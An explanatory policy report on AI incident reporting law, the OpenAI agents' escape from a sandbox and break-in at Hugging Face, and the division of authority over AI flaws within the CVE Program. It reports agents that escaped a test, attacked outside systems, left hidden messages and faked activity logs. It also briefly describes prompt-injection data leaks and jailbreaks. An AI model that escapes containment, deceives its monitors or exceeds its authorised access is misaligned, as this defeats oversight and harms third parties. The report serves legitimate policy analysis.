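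Most failures never produce a public document like these, so the registries rely heavily on journalists. McGregor had hoped that companies would contribute their own incidents, but after eight years this has not happened on the scale he wanted. He blames liability in particular. A frank internal account of how a product hurt someone helps engineers, but the injured person's lawyers can use it too. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. This gives companies even more reason to avoid writing such accounts.

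Press coverage favours famous companies, dramatic events and stories in English. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge this and warn against using incident counts to compare companies' safety. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, appears in at least six titles from the May to July batch, and its competitor Zoox appears in two. To work out which company's cars are safer, a reader would also need to know how far each fleet drove and how many of its accidents went unreported.

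## When do the law and regulators decide?

Several laws require companies to report serious failures to a public authority. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers attacks on software and connected devices. The US has no comprehensive federal AI law, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

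| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or other serious harm linked to a high-risk system | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Critical safety incident" | Same as SB 53 | Attackers exploit a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security |
| First judge | Provider | Provider | Developer | Developer | Manufacturer |
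| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for details, final report later |
| Recipient | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | National incident response team and ENISA |
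| Publicity | No automatic publication | No automatic publication | Closed to records requests; state summary from 2027 | No automatic publication | Manufacturer must inform affected users |
| Maximum penalty | Set by each member state | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
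| In effect in early December 2026? | Not in practice | Yes | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |

Article 73 has no practical effect yet because the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on the proposed amendment, explains that until the classification rules apply, no AI system counts as high-risk, and duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on that classification apply to nobody. The Commission also missed its 2 August 2025 deadline for guidance on Article 73. It published a draft that September (European Commission, 2025), which Latvijas Banka still listed as a draft after the Omnibus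 had passed.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began a year later. Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

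### The company judges first

Under all five duties, the company first decides whether it has anything to report. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to its AI system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report even if it only suspects a link. Suppose that in 2028, software that ranks emergency calls puts one too low in the queue and the caller dies. If the provider learns of the death on 1 March and suspects its software, it must report by 11 March, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. But if the provider blames an overworked dispatcher, it sends no report and the authority's seven-day period does not start.

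The 15-day outer limit does not fully solve this problem, because it runs from when the provider becomes aware of a "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident where an AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm (full wording in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). A provider that blames something else for the harm can argue that it never became aware of a serious incident.

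California's threshold is much higher. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of them require actual harm:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
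- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter, but it runs from when the developer identifies a qualifying incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The Cyber Resilience Act requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw, and the manufacturer is usually the first to weigh that evidence. China's rule on software vulnerabilities likewise relies on companies to report them.

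Under SB 53, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Counsel Stack. A developer therefore has to give reasons for reporting an event but not for leaving it unreported. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the law's general approach, in which companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims. The paper adds that California still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

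The public can check even less, because SB 53 incident reports are closed to records requests, CalMatters (2025) reports. Even the versions legislators see may have trade secrets removed. Outsiders cannot tell whether a year had no incidents or whether no one reported them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee of California's State Assembly, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

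### Overruling the company

Regulators can reject some of a company's classifications. Under the AI Act, a provider may exempt a system from the high-risk rules, even though its use is on the high-risk list, if the provider considers the actual risk insignificant and records its reasons. For example, it might say that its university admissions tool only sorts incoming documents. If the tool actually ranks applicants, Article 80 allows the authorities to override the exemption, and they can fine the provider if it used the exemption to evade the rules. The Commission can also decide that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk even if its provider disagrees. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a national response team can inform users about a flaw if the manufacturer fails to do so in time.

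These powers are of little use if nobody reports problems to the regulator. The AI Act allows anyone who suspects a breach to complain, and California must accept incident reports from the public, but outsiders rarely see what happens in a company's test systems. Employees do see this, and SB 53 protects some of those who report problems. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the protection does not cover outside organisations that evaluate models, although they may be the first to notice a problem.

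### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave the first public notice that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

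OpenAI (2026) described the event as "an unprecedented cyber incident", and later as a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI thus conceded that the event was serious, but its descriptions don't establish whether it had broken any rule. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached "critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this. The answer could have legal consequences, because SB 53 also allows the attorney general to seek penalties from a large developer that does not follow its published framework.

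At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Because the break-in caused no deaths or injuries and limited financial damage, only the law's category for deceptive models could apply. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That description seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking in a controlled environment and was not designed to produce an attack on a real company.

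When they wrote in July, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Better evidence came in late August, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. If those logs were part of OpenAI's monitoring, faking them looks like the deception the law describes.

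The state had announced its view before this evidence was public. It may still have been right, since the law also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part to prove. They note that the event caused little financial damage and no physical injury. But the damage from one break-in is a poor measure of the risk of future ones, and a model leaving its test environment and attacking a stranger's servers is at least some evidence of greater danger. The state's position was reasonable on 10 August but looked weaker by the end of the month.

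The uncertainty is also a flaw in the law. A company may need a long investigation to establish whether its model was deceptive, yet a main purpose of reporting is to prompt such investigations. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that show advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or failures of security, even if no one has been hurt. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair objection to a very broad duty, but California could require reports of attacks on third parties without requiring one for every stolen password. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

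### From an investigation by permission to a lawsuit

OpenAI chose to give METR and Redwood access, and they accepted its limits. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains little evidence about whether OpenAI was careless.

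The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Pennsylvania joined a coalition of states that demanded information from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says the model was an internal research prototype never intended for public release. The difference matters because some legal duties apply only once a company has put a model on the market.

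On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and also called the company a public nuisance. Neither claim depends on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the complaint alleges OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes Bonta as saying that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Axios reports that OpenAI's own technical report identified warning signs weeks before the break-in, which gives his claim some support.

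OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also cited the technical report it had published and the independent one it had commissioned. The first point is a better argument about fairness than about liability, because a risk known throughout the industry is easier to foresee. The court had not ruled on any of this by early December.

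One part of California's government had thus found that OpenAI had nothing to report, while another accused the company of endangering the public. Both can be right, because a company can act unlawfully without triggering a particular reporting duty. The first finding therefore did not show that the event was minor.

### Does the AI Act cover a test?

The European Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or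 January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these events, Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Two exemptions could matter. Article 2(6), included in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes models that a company has developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market or into service.

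OpenAI's agents ran on at least two models, and the exemptions may not cover both. The research prototype could plausibly qualify, since OpenAI never meant to sell it. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to exempt, because if OpenAI was already offering it in the EU at the time, it was neither a research-only model nor being tested before its launch.

The Commission might also argue that the break-in exposed a wider failure to assess risks during internal research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as such a failure. This would fit Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Commission would still have to link the test to a model that the Act covers. The break-in also happened in July, before the Commission could impose fines under these rules. A case about failures that continued after 2 August would avoid that difficulty.

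### What compulsion can and cannot do

Courts and regulators can demand evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. The AI Incident Database lists the break-in, but its editors depend on public sources. The Commission can require documents and evaluate a model itself, and a US court can enforce a subpoena. Even then, the evidence may come slowly. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, the state had legal power over OpenAI for months and learned little that was not already public.

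Courts and regulators can also impose consequences. California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the total would be only $200,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or deceived customer. A court order could matter more. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. The Commission's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be a much stronger deterrent for a company of OpenAI's size.

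These powers depend heavily on what regulators hear about. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, and the Commission then sent its requests to those two companies. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary reporting brings more scrutiny to companies that share information than to less cooperative ones. A reporting duty with a lower threshold would reduce that disadvantage, if the regulator could detect companies that didn't report.

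Legal action is also slow. California sued 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, and the EU had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Companies that might be attacked next need a warning within hours or days. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline comes closest to providing one, but it covers flaws in products. An agent that attacks a stranger without instructions also does not fit neatly under the term "malicious actor" in the Act's definition.

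Courts don't give flaws technical names either. A judge may rule that OpenAI was a public nuisance without identifying which behaviour of which model was the flaw, or whether other companies' models share it. The software flaws that the agents exploited can get CVE IDs, but engineers have no shared identifier to look up for the agents' tendency to break out of a test. Regulators could ask for such an identifier in their reporting forms, but SB 53 requires only a plain description.

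Agreement across borders is harder still, because each authority applies its own definition. The European Commission and a judge in San Francisco could disagree about whether OpenAI failed to assess a risk, and neither would be bound by the other's decision. Authorities could at least share evidence. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. They also note that some US state laws restrict what states may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI, so a warning sign in Illinois might never reach the federal government.

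## Can anyone pick a favourable forum, or take control of one?

When several bodies judge flaws by different standards, people have a reason to take a case to the one most likely to agree with them. Lawyers call this forum shopping. A researcher who wants a CVE ID can keep asking CNAs until one assigns it. A vendor that wants to avoid a finding can steer reports to a channel that doesn't issue findings. People can also get favourable decisions by gaining influence over the body that makes them, though this is slower. It can end in capture, where the body serves the parties it is meant to judge.

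### Asking until somebody agrees

The CVE Program had more than 530 CNAs by August 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026), but people seeking a CVE number can't choose freely among them. A CNA must stay within its scope, and most vendors' scopes cover only their own products. The realistic alternatives are CNAs with broad scopes, such as security research firms, bug bounty companies and the CNAs of last resort. Daniel Stenberg of curl therefore overstated the choice when he complained in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) that people could get a number from any of a few hundred CNAs without giving many details.

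The CVE Program's August 2026 rules cover what happens when scopes overlap. If CNAs can't agree on who should assign an ID, rule 4.2.16.5 gives the decision to the lowest body that oversees them all. Under rule 4.2.16.6, a vendor that learns of a flaw in a component somebody else makes must notify the maker and let it decide first, if the maker is a CNA. The next three rules deal with repeat requests and public flaws:

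- CNAs should take reasonable steps to detect repeat requests, and should consider how other CNAs resolved the earlier ones (4.2.16.7).
- They should ask whether the requester has already gone to another CNA, and may send the requester back there (4.2.16.8).
- If the flaw is already public, they should coordinate with other appropriate CNAs before assigning an ID (4.2.16.9).

These three are recommendations, and asking about earlier requests works only if the requester answers honestly. CNAs coordinate largely by email and have no shared record of earlier requests, so a researcher who hides a refusal has a good chance of going undetected, at least if the flaw is obscure.

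But the researcher may not keep the number. If another CNA had a more appropriate scope, the Root should transfer the record to that CNA, which can reject the record if it concludes that no vulnerability exists. A vendor that is a CNA can therefore undo some of the results of forum shopping, while other vendors have to use the dispute procedure. This helps explain why curl and OpenVPN became CNAs.

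A second request can also be a legitimate appeal. In the case the CVE Board discussed in January 2026, the second CNA knew that the vendor had refused and had to answer the vendor's reasons before it published the record. Forum shopping does the most damage when the second body doesn't know that the first one refused.

### Calling dibs

The CVE Board's minutes contain more about flaws that no CNA would number than about CNAs competing to number them. In November 2025 the chair of the program's Researcher Working Group told the Board that CNAs frequently each said another CNA was responsible for a flaw, which the minutes call the "Spider-Man" effect. This sometimes happened while attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

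The program had been testing a remedy since at least September 2025, when the CVE Board heard about a protocol for "claiming dibs". A CNA announces in a private GitHub repository that it intends to assign an ID, so others know to leave the flaw to it. The trial is meant for prominent public flaws that lack an ID, and the program encourages CNAs with broad scopes to take part. By November the trial had helped coordinate more than ten cases. The group planned to bring in more CNAs and make the discussions public.

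Ten or so cases show that the idea can work, but not how well it would handle a doubtful flaw. A CNA that thinks a flaw isn't real has no reason to call dibs on it, so if the others defer to the first claim, the CNA most willing to number the flaw decides. This hardly matters when attackers are already using the flaw, but it could matter for a disputed prompt injection. Public discussions would help, because anyone could see whether another CNA had objected. The August 2026 rules on overlapping scopes do not mention dibs, although rule 4.2.16.9 recommends similar coordination.

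### How much does persistence help?

No one has measured how often CNAs accept reports that describe no real flaw, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose each of five forums wrongly accepts 10% of non-flaws, and each judges independently. A reporter who is willing to try all five fails only if every forum refuses, so the chance of success is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Suppose that five forums judge reports independently, and that each accepts 80% of real flaws and 10% of non-flaws. A reporter who takes a non-flaw to all five has about a 41% chance of getting it accepted by at least one, roughly four times the chance at a single forum. If reporters brought 20 real flaws and 80 non-flaws to one forum, it would accept 16 real flaws and 8 non-flaws, so a third of its entries would be wrong. If every reporter kept trying until a forum accepted the report, the five forums together would accept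 nearly all of the real flaws but also about 33 non-flaws, and more than 60% of the entries would be wrong.

Requiring all five forums to agree would keep out almost every non-flaw but accept only about 33% (0.8^5) of real flaws. A company's own process can also turn away many real flaws if a report must get past a bounty platform's screeners, the security team and the staff who assign CVE IDs, even when each group is fairly accurate.

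Real forums seldom judge independently, since they often apply the same rules and read the same vendor statement. If all five always reached the same verdict, trying more than one would be pointless. The persistent reporter's chance would fall back to 10%, and 80% of real flaws would be accepted even if all five forums had to agree. If the forums reached a common verdict in half of the cases and judged independently in the rest, these two figures would be about 25% and 56%.

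Forums can also make different mistakes. If each of the five wrongly accepted a different 10% of non-flaws, a reporter who tried them all would get half of non-flaws accepted. If each missed a different 20% of real flaws, no real flaw would be missed by all five. AI may be closer to this case than ordinary software is, because security agencies, incident databases and companies' safety teams look for different things.

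Rule 4.2.16.7 calls for a CNA to consider earlier decisions, which makes verdicts more alike. This limits forum shopping, but it also weakens appeals. If a vendor wrongly refuses a real flaw, an independent second forum in this example has an 80% chance of correcting the mistake, but that chance falls to zero if the forum adopts the vendor's verdict.

### Going where nobody makes a finding

A vendor that leaves products out of its scope loses the right of first refusal for them, and a CNA of last resort can number their flaws. The same applies to old products that the vendor no longer supports. A vendor that wanted as few findings as possible would do better to claim a broad scope and seldom assign an ID.

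A vendor might also look for a lenient Root. The CVE Program allows a new CNA to join under MITRE or any other Root. Roots can add rules for their own CNAs and give extra guidance on what counts as a vulnerability, so that the program can adapt to different industries, legal regimes and cultures. These additions must not conflict with the main rules, and a top-level Root has to approve them. No public case shows a vendor choosing a Root for its leniency. Eight CNAs have moved from MITRE to ENISA, but ENISA has been recruiting European organisations, so geography is a more likely explanation.

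Restrictive reporting terms have become less useful since August 2026, because a vendor that imposes them can now lose its right of first refusal. Labels are more effective, especially for AI. A researcher could challenge Anthropic's "informational" ratings for Claude Code because command injection is a familiar vulnerability. But when OpenAI treats a jailbreak as a safety issue, a Root would usually have little basis for overruling the company.

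A vendor can also admit several flaws but put them all under one number. A customer who counts IDs then sees one problem, and a security team can't easily track which of the flaws attackers are using. The CVE Board discussed such records in September 2026. It planned to replace "should" with "must" in the rules that call for one ID per vulnerability, and to review known cases. The minutes mention the growing number of flaws that AI finds, so some CNAs may combine records to save work rather than to hide anything.

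### An economic model of forum shopping

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, analysed how the owner of an idea chooses who should certify it. For example, a company might want a standards body to endorse its technology. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the basic version, in which a user who adopts the technology gains

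U = a + b + c

Here *a* is the technology's visible strength, *b* is its hidden quality, and *c* is the value of any concessions to users, such as a free licence. Concessions reduce the owner's profit, π(c). The owner first chooses a certifier and a level of concessions. The certifier then learns *b* and endorses the technology if

a + b + c + α × π(c) ≥ 0

The number α is the weight the certifier gives to the owner's profit, so a friendly certifier has a high α and accepts lower quality. Users can't see *b*, but they know how friendly the certifier is. They adopt an endorsed technology only if the average quality of what that certifier would endorse is high enough for them to expect a gain.

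Suppose there are no concessions, the profit is 1, and *b* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. An owner whose technology has a visible strength of −0.2 can choose a certifier with an α of 0.8, which endorses it whenever *b* is at least −0.6. This happens 80% of the time, and the average *b* after an endorsement is 0.2, just enough to persuade users. If the visible strength were −0.6, the same certifier's endorsement would not persuade them. The owner would need a tougher certifier with an α of 0.4, which would endorse the technology only 40% of the time.

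Lerner and Tirole explain that a tough certifier is less likely to approve a technology, but its approval is worth more. Owners of weak technologies therefore choose tougher certifiers and offer more concessions, while owners of strong ones can choose friendly certifiers.

Chiao and colleagues tested this on nearly 60 standards bodies. Those friendlier to technology owners tended to demand fewer concessions, as the model predicts, and the pattern was stronger in fields with many competing bodies. Their theory doesn't clearly predict the pattern in fields with only a few bodies. The study gives the model decent support in its original setting, though the data describe the bodies' rules, not individual owners' choices, and leave out bodies that had already closed.

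The model partly fits a researcher who wants a CVE ID, because an ID is a kind of certificate. If people trusted IDs from lenient CNAs less, a researcher with a weak claim would need an ID from a strict CNA. But a scanner matches an ID whichever CNA assigned it, and an employer who sees "a CVE on their CV" probably won't check which one did. Without that scepticism, researchers can choose the most lenient CNA available and lose nothing.

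The model fits a software vendor much less well. In the model, an owner who gets no endorsement gets no users. A vendor already has users, who normally keep using the product unless somebody finds a flaw, so it has no need for an endorsement and gains nothing from a tough forum in return for the extra risk of a finding. This would change if customers treated a lack of published flaws as a warning sign, but they would have to distinguish a safe product from one whose vendor hides its flaws, which is difficult from outside.

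*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) comes closer to both cases. In its model, applicants start with a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, then move to an easier one if rejected, like a researcher who goes from one CNA to the next. The paper also describes credit rating agencies that agreed not to publish ratings a company disliked, sometimes in return for a "break-up fee". Like the vendor, the company wanted to keep an unfavourable judgement hidden.

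An obvious remedy is to publish every refusal, but the later version, by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), found that compulsory transparency can leave buyers less informed. Applicants who fear a public rejection may avoid the demanding certifier. This is less of a worry for CVE IDs, because the rules already require researchers to start with the CNA that has the most appropriate scope. Publishing a refusal could still reveal a flaw that isn't yet public, so it would have to wait until the details were public.

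Some forum shoppers mainly want speed. *What to Buy When Forum Shopping?*, Gaessler and Lefouili's study of German patent cases from 2003 to 2008, found that plaintiffs preferred courts with shorter proceedings, especially when suing a competitor. Curl's dispute took 134 days, so a researcher might try another CNA just to get a quicker answer.

### Four routes to capture

**Funding.** The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* puts the value of MITRE's contract with CISA, the program's only federal sponsor, at $57.8 million. It also reports that Board members asked for the exact terms without success. One member then filed a freedom of information request, which the government denied for lack of detail. When a member asked again in January 2026, the Secretariat again said it could not provide the contract. The Board, which approves the program's rules, therefore can't see what the program's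 main funder pays MITRE to do. That would make improper influence hard to detect, but there is no evidence that CISA has ever used the money to change a decision about a flaw.

**Seats on the Board.** The Board's September 2026 minutes list 24 members. Eight are listed with companies that make software or hardware: Microsoft, GitHub (which Microsoft owns), Red Hat, Broadcom, F5, CrowdStrike, Panasonic and Black Duck. CISA has three members, and NIST and MITRE have one each. Four belong to smaller security organisations or groups, and the minutes give no affiliation for the other seven. Of the 13 members present at that meeting, six came from the software and hardware companies.

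None of the listed organisations is mainly a user of software, such as a bank or hospital, although the program started a working group for users of its records in 2025. Vendors are therefore well placed to influence the rules, but recent changes don't suggest that they control the Board. The August 2026 rules gave vendors an exemption for well-documented default settings but also took first refusal away from vendors with restrictive reporting terms, which a Board that served only vendors would have had little reason to do.

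**The vendor's information.** MITRE adopted the curl project's own explanation when it ruled on the leading-dot bug, though it also considered the researcher's evidence and may well have been right. Anyone could check the argument because curl's code and the discussion of the bug were public. In a dispute about a model on a company's own servers, only the company would have the logs and weights, and the CNA rules give a Root no power to demand them. Controlling the evidence seems the most serious way for a company to influence rulings on AI flaws, since it can affect even an honest judge with no ties to the company.

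**Staff who change sides.** Tod Beardsley, formerly of CISA, now sits on the Board under the name of a hackers' group. Such moves spread expertise that few people have, and nothing suggests that this one affected a decision. The issue could grow with AI. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the CISA branch that helps oversee CVE, told Nextgov/FCW that the program may need AI expertise in its leadership. Many people with that expertise work for AI companies.

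The evidence mostly shows that these methods are available, and in some cases that people have used them, but not how often they lead to wrong decisions.

| Method | What is documented | What remains only possible | Main limit in the CNA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher tries another CNA | OpenVPN's rejected reports; the January 2026 case | Frequent success with non-flaws | CNAs should ask about earlier requests |
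| Vendor picks a Root | CNAs have moved between Roots | Moves in search of easier rulings | Extra rules need approval |
| Vendor uses a label that avoids a finding | OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies | Deliberate concealment | Little for most jailbreaks |
| Funding | MITRE's dependence on a contract the Board can't see | Pressure on individual decisions | None |
| Seats on the Board | At least eight of 24 come from vendors | Vendors voting together for their own benefit | Rule changes need notice and a chance to comment |
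| Vendor's information | MITRE's reliance on curl's reasoning | A wrong decision as a result | CNAs should consult others on difficult cases |
| Staff who change sides | Individual moves | Favours for a past or future employer | None |

### Who should run the CVE Program?

The contract scare of April 2025 started a public dispute over who might capture the program. That September, CISA published a two-page plan for it. According to the plan, software companies are torn between telling users about flaws and protecting their own money and reputation. Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, warned that private entities "face conflicts of interest, prioritizing shareholder value over national security". The Record also quotes Andersen on the danger of "industry capture".

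Several Board members, speaking anonymously, disagreed. They wanted an international body supported by the US government, other governments and companies. They said that CISA had never been the program's steward and that voluntary contributors supplied about 90% of the program's material. The Record's figures support the 90% estimate. Over six months in 2025, US taxpayers paid for about 2,264 new records, or 9.6% of the total. But this share understates the American role, because the other CNAs also published through US-funded infrastructure.

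CISA is right about vendors' incentives, but that is little reason to put CISA in charge. Vendors gained the first say over their own products while CISA was the sponsor, and they would keep it under a new owner unless the rules changed. The point about shareholders doesn't apply to the CVE Foundation, because a non-profit has none. The foundation could still come to depend on donations from software companies, so its accounts would need as much scrutiny as MITRE's contract. Any new steward would also have to deal with MITRE, which owns the CVE trademark.

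The two sides may be closer than they sound, since CISA's plan included a search for more varied funding and the foundation called their goals compatible. In 2026 two members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed writing the program into law with a 15-member board. CISA, NIST and the top-level CVE authorities would have permanent seats, and members from industry, academia, the research community and foreign governments would rotate. The House Rules Committee did not select the proposal, so the full House never voted on it.

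Cerkovnik welcomed legal recognition but warned that rigid rules on who can serve would make it harder to adapt to AI. The concern is reasonable, but CISA would also keep more discretion without such rules. Fixed seats would do more than CISA's assurances to stop one group from taking over, because a future government could not quietly change the balance.

ENISA wants to share authority more widely. Europe has about a fifth of all CNAs, and Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA described a system in which organisations in Europe, Japan and perhaps other regions would each oversee the CNAs near them. This would make the program harder for any one government or industry to capture. But if each region heard its own appeals, vendors with offices in several regions would have more forums to choose from. The program could reduce that risk by tying each vendor to one region and having the Council of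 Roots settle conflicting interpretations. The council would then hold some of the central power that regional control was supposed to spread.

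## How should authority over AI flaws be divided?

The main proposals for dividing this authority differ in who gives the first verdict and who can overrule it. Three cases help to compare them:

- The leak: text hidden in a support ticket makes an AI agent copy confidential data to an attacker, as in the ServiceNow test, and the vendor replies that the agent worked as intended.
- The jailbreak: one prompt gets five companies' models to explain how to make a poison.
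- The biased lender: a model that a bank uses marks down loan applicants from one ethnic group, with no attacker involved.

One procedure is unlikely to suit all three. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that security reporting assumes an attacker harms a system's operator, whereas safety reporting protects other people from the system. A company with a leaky agent is itself a victim and usually wants the leak fixed. The bank may not notice any harm, and the applicants it turns down cannot see how the model treated everyone else.

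### Extend CVE, or start a second list?

The least disruptive option is to keep the CVE Program and finish its guidance on AI, some of which its AI Working Group has already drafted. In its request for comments on the NVD, NIST asks whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for AI, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). Reports would still go to the vendor first, and to a Root if the vendor refused. The leak could get a number this way within about a week of publication, and either side could dispute the result.

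The other two cases fit badly. Five vendors could each refuse to number the jailbreak, and the biased lender would not qualify without a new definition of vulnerability. Leiserson and Lord want the CVE Program's successor to list "actionable" vulnerabilities, meaning that records give readers enough information to act. Widening the definition could work against that goal, because a security team can restrict a leaky agent but cannot retrain somebody else's model.

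A separate list could include all three cases. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) suggests one called Common Flaws and Exposures, and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) already numbers its entries. Independent authorities could run such a list on the model of GCVE, which Dulaunoy (2026) describes in *GCVE* as a network of "independently governed, machine-readable assertions". One authority could name the jailbreak and list the five models under it, perhaps on the day the report arrived. Another could later add that one of those models now resists it.

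But a vendor that objected would have no higher body to appeal to. The leak might get both an AI number and a CVE ID, and a customer who checked only one list could miss it. A new list also needs people to maintain it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 public vulnerability entries in AVID, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and notes that AVID does not cover problems in deployment or operation. The leak came from how ServiceNow's agents were set up, so it would fit poorly in AVID.

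### A panel that can overrule the company

Cattell and colleagues' main proposal is an independent panel for appeals. They argue that a vendor should not be the only judge of a flaw, especially when nobody else can verify it. Their process has four steps:

1. The vendor publishes a model card, a document that describes what the whole system is for and which known problems the vendor does not plan to fix.
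2. A user submits inputs and outputs, and explains how they contradict the card.
3. The vendor checks whether the examples support the claim and whether the behaviour violates the card. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.
4. If the vendor rejects the report, the user can appeal to the panel, which can ask for the vendor's private data and keep sensitive parts of it from the user.

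This works well in the case of the biased lender. If the card promises equal treatment, the panel could compare the complaint with the bank's full lending records, which no applicant can see. The outcome of the leak case depends more on the card's wording. The researcher would win if the card promises that agents respect each user's access rights, but wording that gives agents an administrator's privileges would help the vendor. In the jailbreak case, the panel would have to read five cards, and a company that promised nothing about poisons could win its appeal, though at least the same people would hear all five appeals.

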